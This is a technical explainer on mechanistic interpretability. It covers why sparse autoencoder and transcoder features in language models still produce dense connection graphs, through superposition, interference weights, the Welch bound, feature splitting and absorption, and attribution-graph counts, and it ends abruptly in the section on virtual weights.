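# Why sparse features can still yield dense interaction graphs between features

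## Features, sparse dictionaries and the connections between features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by taking apart its internal computation. For language models, researchers usually look first for the pieces the model computes with, called features, and then for the ways those features act on one another, called circuits. A main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active features. Even a short list of features can have many connections, and graphs of these connections are often too crowded to read until most of the lines are deleted.

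### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately using many simple nonlinear units called neurons. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so at any point in the stack the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the earlier parts.

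This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. Its width is the same at every layer, ranging from hundreds of dimensions in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

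Individual neurons are mostly poor units of study because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions representing different features overlap.

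In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, at angles to each other. The stored features then interfere, so one active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. Rare features seldom occur together, so this interference causes little error.

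A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are overlapping directions, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning to rebuild the model's activity from a few parts. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one place in the model, for one token. The SAE computes

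$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry $a_i$ is the activation of one feature (some papers say "latent"). Each feature has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{enc}$ that determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{dec}$ that the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. The full set of features is the dictionary, which usually has many more features than $x$ has entries. For an MLP layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples.

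Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L_{SAE} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalizes activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of features active per token, but a count gives no gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of activations instead. Another design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

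An SAE describes a state of the network, which is not yet a computation. Between a feature at the input of an MLP and a feature at its output lie all the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a typical SAE feature is a mixture of very many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid the neurons by training a sparse stand-in for the whole MLP. Their transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE. It takes the MLP's input, however, and its target is the MLP's output:

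$$L_{TC} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

The more tractable transcoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from an SAE trained on the same inputs.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) goes one step further. Similar features tend to recur at several layers in a row, and a graph built from separate transcoders has to show each copy. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced for this work, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The rebuilt output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to $\ell$. The loss is

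$$L_{CLT} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{dec,i} \rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\right),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the rebuilt one, $c$ a constant, and $W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ all the decoder directions of feature $i$ laid end to end. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a clearly active feature costs about $\lambda$ however active it is, which makes the penalty close to a true count.

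All three losses penalize active features, but none has a term for connections. A feature that depends on two earlier features incurs the same penalty as an equally active feature that depends on two thousand. Bricken and colleagues point out that their training makes no use of a feature's downstream effects. They count this as an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check on the features.

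The post *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* observes that once a feature is active, giving it extra decoder directions adds very little to the CLT's penalty. For example, a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers has a combined decoder norm only twice that of a feature that writes to one layer at the same strength, because the combined norm is the square root of the sum of the squared norms.

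Drori (2025) notes in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* that each feature in an ordinary SAE is slightly sensitive to many earlier features, and that these weak connections can add up to a large effect. Drori finds this unsurprising, since training rarely produces a property that it doesn't optimise for, and proposes tracking both L0 and C, the number of connections per feature. Low L0 is called node sparsity and low C edge sparsity. Low C makes a feature easier to understand, just as a computer function with ten inputs is easier to follow than one with ten thousand.

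### Three things called a connection

Papers on feature circuits use "connection" to mean at least three different quantities, and a graph can be dense by one of these measures and nearly empty by another.

The **virtual weight** is a property of the trained dictionaries alone. Everything a feature writes goes into the residual stream, and everything a later feature reads comes out of it, so the strength of the direct link between source feature $s$ and target feature $t$ is a dot product:

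$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t ,$$

with $d_s$ the decoder direction of the source and $e_t$ the encoder direction of the target. For a CLT, $d_s$ is the sum of the source's decoder directions for all layers from its own up to the one just before the target. No prompt enters the formula, and the value is the same on every input.

The **attribution** belongs to one prompt. It multiplies the weight by the source's activation there:

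$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

For the direct path through the residual stream, $w_{s \to t}$ is just $V_{st}$. Attention adds paths by which a feature on one token affects a feature on a later token, and the strength of these paths varies with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues hold the prompt's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, which makes all these effects linear. The attributions to a feature then sum to its total input before the activation threshold. An attribution graph shows the attributions for one prompt as edges. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

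The **Jacobian entry** is a derivative,

$$J_{ts} = \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s} ,$$

the rate at which the target's activation would change if the source's were nudged. It is the natural measure when a real MLP, and not a transcoder, lies between two SAEs. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, define it for exactly that arrangement. Because the neurons in between are nonlinear, the entry generally changes from input to input. Li's formulation shows how it relates to the virtual weight. Li takes the derivative of the target's score before any selection, which equals $e_t^{\top} M d_s$, with $M$ the matrix of derivatives of whatever part of the model lies between the two dictionaries. If nothing lies between them, $M$ drops out and the virtual weight remains.

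An invented example with two features shows how the three quantities can differ. The residual stream has two dimensions, with $d_s = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $e_t = (2,\ 1)$. The virtual weight is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The target activates when its total input exceeds 5, and its activation is the amount above 5.

| Prompt | Source activation | Input to target from elsewhere | Target activation | Virtual weight | Attribution | Jacobian entry |
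|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On prompt A the source activates the target. On prompt B the source is inactive, so it contributes nothing (a weight of 2 times an activation of 0), and other features account for all of the target's activation. The derivative is still 2 because it describes what would happen if the source became active. (Farnik and colleagues set the derivative to zero for inactive sources, which removes such cases.) On prompt C the source is active, but its contribution is too small to bring the target over its threshold. An attribution graph would show no edge because it would not include the target as a node.

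If the source responds only to Hebrew text and the target only to baseball scores, every prompt that activates the target is like prompt B, and the weight of 2 never has any effect, however large it looks in a list. Ameisen and colleagues report that in their CLTs, features that never fire together on real text can still have large virtual weights between them. Weights like these, which exist because features overlap and which either harm the model's performance or do nothing for it, are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their group turned to graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid them.

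### What "dense" can mean

Single-prompt graphs leave out inactive features, yet they can still have millions of edges for a short prompt, which makes them unreadable. This is puzzling because few features are active at each token position. Ameisen and colleagues count on the order of a hundred, in dictionaries of up to 30 million, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an average L0 close to 100 for the widely used SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The cause might be that the dictionaries were not trained to have few connections, or that the network itself computes through very many small influences. Drori leans towards the first explanation but leaves the question open, since the expectation that a feature depends on only a few others may need adjusting if dictionaries trained for few connections cannot be made to work.

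People who call a graph dense do not always mean the same thing. They may mean that most virtual weights are nonzero. This is a property of the dictionaries, and it is nearly always true because two directions in a shared space are almost never exactly perpendicular.

They may instead mean that there are many edges on a given prompt, among the features active there. Whether such a graph counts as dense depends on the denominator. With two dictionaries of 32,000 features, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for each token. If 32 features are active on each side, as in the experiments of Farnik and colleagues, at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Any such graph is extremely sparse as a share of the billion, but it may be full as a share of the 1,024, which is the denominator Farnik and colleagues use. They describe ordinary SAEs as giving sparse features on both sides of an MLP and a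 dense graph between them. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for connections between SAEs, points out that raw counts and proportions can both mislead. A raw count of connections favours small dictionaries, even densely connected ones, while a proportion improves when inactive features are added. For example, ten features fully joined to ten others have 100 edges out of 100 possible, but if 90 dead features are added to each side, the same 100 edges are 1 per cent of the possible total.

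The sense of "dense" most relevant to explanation is that many edges *matter*, meaning that removing them would change what the model does. Finding out whether an edge matters takes an experiment or an estimate, because its presence and the size of its weight don't establish this. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, separate two measures. A weight's effectiveness is how far it moves the model's output probabilities, in either direction. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's prediction loss, and is negative if the loss falls.

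One example comes from a one-layer transformer completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Although this weight contributes every time "IN" appears, other paths outweigh it. Its effectiveness is therefore around a thousandth of that of the strongest weights from the same token, and its small effect makes the prediction worse. Ranking the weights from "IN" by size would still put it first.

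## Why few active features can still have many connections

The large weight from "IN" to "utions" never improves predictions on the training text, so it is probably a side effect of the narrow residual stream. A model that passes thousands of features through a few hundred dimensions cannot set the weight between one pair of features without changing the weights between many other pairs.

The number of possible edges explains part of the density, apart from any effect of feature geometry. Suppose each token of a 20-token prompt has 100 active features, spread evenly over the layers of an 18-layer model. The graph then has 2,000 feature nodes, which form about 2 million pairs. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token to an earlier one, so about a million edges are possible. Doubling the number of active features would quadruple that figure. The graph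 would be readable only if most of these edges had weights at or near zero.

### Many features through a narrow stream

Let the source and target dictionaries have $n$ features each, and let $d$ be the width of the residual stream. Put the decoder directions of the sources side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, and the encoder directions of the targets as the columns of a matrix $E$. Each matrix has $d$ rows, and the virtual weights fill an $n$-by-$n$ table:

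$$V = D^{\top} E .$$

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model in which 4,096 transcoder features connect to 4,096 possible output tokens through a 256-dimensional stream. This connection has about 16.8 million weights, but they are computed from two matrices containing only about 2.1 million numbers, so choosing 2 million of the weights would largely determine the other 14 million or so. Over all the paths through the model, 2.9 million parameters produce about 331 million virtual weights.

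The precise limit is on the table's rank, the smallest number of rows from which every other row can be formed as a weighted sum. A table that comes from a product through $d$ dimensions has rank at most $d$. This also holds for a cross-layer transcoder, because a source's decoder directions sum to a single vector in the stream.

Sparse tables often have high rank. In an identity circuit, each feature drives only its own continuation in the next layer, so the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. With 4,096 features, all 4,096 rows are independent, so the table has rank 4,096 and no product through 256 dimensions can equal it. The same is true of any circuit in which each source drives one target of its own. An exact fit depends on the number of independent connections, so a circuit with only 256 such connections would fit, and so would one in which every source drives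 the same target, since that table has rank 1.

If a model represents three features in a two-dimensional stream, the best it can do is point them 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap (a dot product) of $-1/2$. The six off-diagonal zeros in the identity table all become $-1/2$ in the model's version.

### How much overlap the stream forces

A result from 1974, the Welch bound, gives the minimum overlap for any number of features. For $n$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ greater than $d$, the mean squared overlap between different vectors is at least

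$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)} .$$

The bound follows from the $n$-by-$n$ table of all the overlaps. Each vector has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to $n$. The table has rank at most $d$, so at most $d$ of its eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) are nonzero, and these also add up to $n$. The sum of their squares is at least $n^2/d$, its value when $d$ eigenvalues each equal $n/d$. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $n^2/d - n$, and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives the bound.

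For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the bound is $3{,}840/(256 \times 4{,}095) \approx 0.0037$, so the typical (root mean square) overlap is at least 0.06. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the size of a toy network that Olah and colleagues trained, the bound is $80/(20 \times 99) \approx 0.040$, so the typical overlap is at least 0.20. Once $n$ is much larger than $d$, the bound is close to $1/d$ and adding more features hardly changes it. In the 4,096-feature example, each feature overlaps with 4,095 others, and the squares of those overlaps add up to at least 15 on average, compared with 1 for the feature's overlap with itself.

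Virtual weights pair encoder directions with decoder directions, which need not be the same vectors. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the same minimum holds for any table of rank at most $d$ with ones on its diagonal. Without the ones, a model could make the unwanted weights as small as it likes by shrinking all the weights together. In their example, shrinking the readouts of the three vectors at 120 degrees lowers the largest unwanted weight from 0.5 to 0.05, but it also lowers the wanted weights from 1 to between 0.05 and 0.1, so the interference is no smaller in proportion.

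Borobia and colleagues also measured how close the overlap in real dictionaries comes to the minimum. Random directions had at most 1.0005 times the minimum overlap in seven tests. Forty released decoder matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, had between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the minimum, even with the best linear readout. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within 0.7 per cent of the minimum. The extra overlap therefore reflects what the model learned, not the fitting of a dictionary. Most of the overlap in these dictionaries is still the amount that any dictionary of that shape would have.

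The Welch bound applies to an average, so a few large overlaps could satisfy it as well as many small ones. Suppose a model arranged its 4,096 features in 256 groups of 16, with each group pointing along its own axis. Each feature would overlap completely with 15 others and not at all with the remaining 4,080, so 99.6 per cent of the overlap table would be zeros. No arrangement has fewer nonzero pairs. Among any 257 features at least two must overlap, since otherwise the table would contain an identity matrix of rank 257, which is impossible in 256 dimensions. Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have without containing a fully linked group of a given size, then implies that each feature overlaps with at least 15 others on average. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the same two steps to count overlaps above a chosen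 size.

The rank argument on its own forces only 15 unwanted connections per feature, out of a possible 4,095. But the sparse arrangement is useless because the 16 features in a group are indistinguishable. Whenever one is active, the other 15 appear active at full strength. To keep features distinguishable, a model has to spread the overlap thinly, which gives nearly every pair a small nonzero weight.

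### How small weights add up, and how a threshold silences them

Suppose that 100 features are active, each with an activation of 1, and that each has a random overlap of about 0.06 with some target. Roughly half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum is typically about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.06 = 0.6$. A real connection of weight 1 from one active feature contributes 1, so the noise is more than half as large as the signal, even though each overlap contributes only about a sixteenth as much as the real connection. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general size of this noise is $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions.

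The target does not have to pass this noise on. Its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{total input} - b)$, so with a threshold $b$ of 0.5, any total below 0.5 produces an activation of zero. This threshold also subtracts 0.5 from the real signal. The JumpReLU that Ameisen and colleagues use in their transcoders avoids this by leaving values above the threshold unchanged. The three features at 120 degrees need no threshold. When one is active, the other two receive $-1/2$, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the model recovers the active feature exactly even though every weight in the table is nonzero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this works only for sparse inputs. If all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one with nothing active.

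Whether a threshold is enough depends on the noise. The table shows how many inactive features would cross a threshold of 0.5 on one input, assuming the noise is normally distributed and each real signal is 1.

| Features | Width | Active features | Typical overlap | Noise | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | about 4 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.61 | about 800 |
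| 4,096 | 256 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | about 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | about 0.25 |

With 100 features active in 256 dimensions, the threshold switches on about 800 features by mistake and leaves off about 20 of the 100 real ones. With five active, it mostly works. In the last row, a table of a trillion weights, nearly all nonzero, produces almost no errors. Dense weights can therefore have sparse effects if the stream is wide enough for the number of features active at once.

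How wide that is depends on how many inputs the model has to get right. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a given set of $k$ active features and random directions. If

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta},$$

then every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth except with probability $\delta$. For a million features, 100 of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. Garg and colleagues ask for much more, namely that the readings be right for every possible combination of $k$ active features. The width must then grow nearly with the square of $k$, and they prove that a threshold and an activation function do not get around this. With the same numbers, the random dictionary in their proof would take about 2.6 million dimensions, which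 is more than it would take to give every feature a dimension of its own.

A model that stores this many features in a realistic width can therefore be safe from interference only on typical inputs. In the dictionary of 15,300 dimensions, the 100 features that overlap most with a given target would together contribute about 3 to it, three times the real signal, if they were all active at once. Ordinary text may never activate them all together. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network fail.

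Some features often occur together and others rarely do, and a model can take advantage of this. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference. Some of the largest overlaps may then be between features that are never active together, which would explain why some large virtual weights have no effect. Overlap can also help. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions because they occur together, and each then makes the other easier to read. A nonzero weight between two such features comes from overlap but is still useful.

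### What theory allows when a layer computes

The calculations so far concern a layer that passes features along unchanged, but computing new features takes more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m$ output features takes on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons and $m \log m$ parameters. Storing them can take as few as $\log m$ neurons. For a million output features, ignoring constant factors, computing them takes about 4,500 neurons and storing them takes about 20.

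Because of this limit, the 331 million virtual weights of the one-layer model cannot be 331 million independent circuits. The dependent weights may still be useful, because one parameter can contribute to several computations. Olah and colleagues describe a network that must double each of two features. If the network stores them as opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight can double both.

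Each target's threshold also determines how much interference it can tolerate, so the same connections, with the same overlaps, can cause errors at one threshold and not at another. Li and colleagues analyse a layer that has to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. The total input is about 2 if both are, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The best threshold is above the midpoint of 1.5 and closer to 2, because pairs with one active member vastly outnumber pairs with two, which gives false alarms far more chances to occur than misses. For dictionaries very much larger than the number of active features, raising the threshold from 1.5 to near 2 cuts the width needed for all the outputs to be right from $8k \log n$ to $2k \log n$.

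Some theoretical constructions use dense connections on purpose. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. The next step checks whether a particular pair is active by averaging over all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs can also make some of those neurons fire, but this is rare when few inputs are active. Averaging over many neurons keeps the remaining error small and means that no single connection matters much.

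Deleting small weights from a trained model could help distinguish the two mechanisms. If thresholds silence these weights, deleting them all at once should change little. If the model computes by averaging over many weak connections, deleting any one would change little, but deleting them all would destroy the result. The bounds cannot settle which mechanism a trained model uses. They show that nonzero weights are unavoidable under superposition, but Shi and colleagues stress that bounds on reading features back do not directly limit the loss on a model's actual task. There is also no guarantee that training finds the constructions. One of the widths for the pairwise task contains the factor $\log^8 n$, which is about 25 billion for a million features, so it is of little use for understanding networks of realistic size.

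### Connections that interference does not explain

Feature splitting is one reason, unrelated to overlap, that a dictionary can have many connections. A large dictionary often uses several features for what a smaller one represents with a single feature. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens starting with an upper-case L and another for tokens starting with a lower-case l.

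If one concept drives another and the dictionaries split each into $m$ features, one connection can become as many as $m^2$, or 100 for $m = 10$. It becomes only $m$ if each part connects to a single counterpart, such as upper case to upper case. The effect may vanish on a single prompt. A token cannot start with both an upper-case and a lower-case L, so only one of those two features will be active on it. Splitting therefore adds more connections to the table of virtual weights than to the graph of one prompt, except where the parts respond to many of the same tokens.

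Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome variant, which they call absorption, in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In a Gemma autoencoder, one feature activates on words that start with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. That part is only about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so the model receives a similar amount of "starts with S" either way. Absorption happens because the penalty on active features is smaller when one feature is active than when two are.

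Through absorption, the pressure for few active features itself creates connections. If "starts with S" drives five later features and 100 word features have absorbed it, the dictionary needs up to 500 additional connections to represent what five represented before. This is the clearest case for regarding some of the density as an artefact of the method, since the extra connections depend on how the dictionary splits the computation into features, while the model stays the same.

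Repetition across layers has a similar effect. Suppose each layer has its own transcoder, and a source concept is represented by features in six layers and its target by features in four later layers. This one relation can then appear as 24 edges, with up to 15 more among the source features and 6 among the target features. Cross-layer transcoders can merge such copies, and Ameisen and colleagues report that this greatly simplifies the graphs.

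Some features are active very often. Two features that are each active on one token in 10,000 would, if independent, both be active on one token in 100 million, but two that are each active on a fifth of all tokens would both be active on one in 25. Such frequent features appear in many graphs and add edges to them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, mostly in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these features were artifacts of autoencoder training, they removed the directions that the features span from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer such features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect, so the frequent features appear to come from the model itself.

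Many frequently active features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the dictionary uses two features to describe positions along one line. Sun and colleagues identified roles for some of these features, such as tracking how far into a sentence or paragraph the token lies, or promoting words with a certain first letter. Others lie in directions that have almost no direct influence on which token the model predicts. Ablating one of these changed the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens) far more than ablating randomly chosen features. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held the model's normalisation fixed, which suggests that the feature works largely by rescaling the residual stream. Attribution graphs also hold normalisation fixed, so a graph could show this feature with many edges and still leave out most of what it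 does. Other features of the same type had negligible effects on entropy, so frequent activity does not guarantee that a feature's edges matter.

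## How many connections appear in graphs of large language models

The most detailed counts of connections in trained language models come from Ameisen and colleagues, who studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable commercial model from Anthropic.

### Building the graph for one prompt

The method first replaces the output of every MLP in the model with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction of it. The resulting replacement model has features where the original had neurons. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. Reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer.

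The replacement model agrees with the original only half the time, which makes it unreliable for explaining a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators in its normalisation steps, and the difference between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction. They then insert these into the replacement model as constants. On that prompt, this local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. Because the constants guarantee the match, it does not show that the two models use the same mechanisms, and the models can respond differently when researchers change an activation.

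With attention and normalisation fixed, the effects of one feature on another are linear, and the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} M_{\ell}\, e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction that the source writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction, and $M_{\ell}$ is a matrix that sums all the routes by which a vector at the source's token in layer $\ell$ can reach the target's token and layer. At each step of a route, the vector either stays in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight from this prompt. Without the routes through attention, the formula reduces to the source's activation times the virtual weight.

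Ameisen and colleagues compute all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the model. The pass starts from the target's encoder direction, at the point where the target reads the residual stream, and holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed. For every earlier layer and token, it yields a vector that measures how strongly the target responds to anything written there. The dot product of this vector with a source's decoder direction, times the source's activation, gives that source's contribution to the target. A full graph takes one pass for every active feature. To save computation, they sometimes start at the output, process the most influential features first, and leave the rest of the graph uncomputed.

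### Nodes and edges on a short prompt

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and an average L0 of 88. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features and an average L0 of 235. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 feature nodes. Edges never run from a later token to an earlier one, so there are 210 possible pairs of source and target tokens, counting those where both are the same token. Each pair of tokens gives $235 \times 235 = 55{,}225$ pairs of features. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, the source is in an earlier layer than the target in slightly less than half of these feature pairs, which leaves between 5 and 6 million possible edges.

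| Model | Active features per token | Feature nodes, 20 tokens | Possible edges, 20 tokens | Possible edges, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 88 | 1,760 | about 0.8 million | about 18 million |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 4,700 | 5 to 6 million | 130 to 140 million |

The Haiku figures are ranges because Anthropic has not published how many layers the model has. Because feature directions overlap, nearly all the possible edges have some nonzero value, which fits the millions of edges that Ameisen and colleagues report. In the 20-token Haiku graph, the average feature would have about 1,200 inputs. Most of these inputs have little influence by the method's own measure, and its default pruning typically keeps only about one edge in 500.

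These counts depend as much on the dictionaries as on the language models. L0 depends on the weight $\lambda$ of the sparsity penalty, which researchers choose. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave graphs they could interpret. For Haiku, they had to raise the penalty as the dictionaries grew to keep L0 from rising too. A lower L0 would mean far fewer edges, but a dictionary of the same size would then usually reconstruct the model's activity less accurately. The Haiku dictionary already has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, against about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, so matching the smaller model's accuracy with 30 million features would probably take even more active features.

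A graph can also have few edges between features because the dictionary fails to capture much of the model's computation. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops wherever one appears. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the features behind the refusal got their input.

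Fixing the attention patterns leaves out the interactions through which features determine which tokens an attention head attends to. Each interaction involves a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, so including them would greatly increase the number of connections.

Other groups have since built such graphs for small open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describe results for Gemma 2 2B, Llama models and GPT-2. The graphs generally made sense, but some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. In many cases, there were enough error nodes to obscure the important circuits.

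### Why per-layer graphs have longer paths

Another measure of a graph's complexity is the number of steps from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and the average path length weights each path by its strength. For example, if an output gets half its input directly from a token and half from a feature that depends only on that token, the average path length is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$.

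For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark", the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Each setup had 10 million features. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 with only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph represented all of these Copenhagen features with features in layer 1.

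The growth of the residual stream may explain why a model writes the same information so many times. Heimersheim and Turner, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, found that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially through the layers of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. The 18-layer model shows the same growth. Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that layers make room for new information by writing it at a larger scale, because they can't easily delete old information. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, so the old information shrinks unless later layers write it again. A per-layer dictionary needs a new feature each time the information is rewritten.

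The shorter path may leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and after that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from that model. Some of the extra edges in the per-layer graph would then be real, though the path lengths alone are not enough to tell how many.

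The advantage of cross-layer transcoders also varies with the test. Lindsey and colleagues compared them with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, using roughly equal numbers of parameters. They measured the replacement score, which is how much of the influence on the output runs from the prompt through features without passing through an error node. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher at a given L0, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

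### Large weights between features that never meet

Single-prompt graphs show what happened on one input. To learn how a feature behaves in general, researchers would like to read its virtual weights. A dictionary of 10 million features spread over 17 layers has about 47 trillion pairs of features in different layers, each with its own weight. (The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer.)

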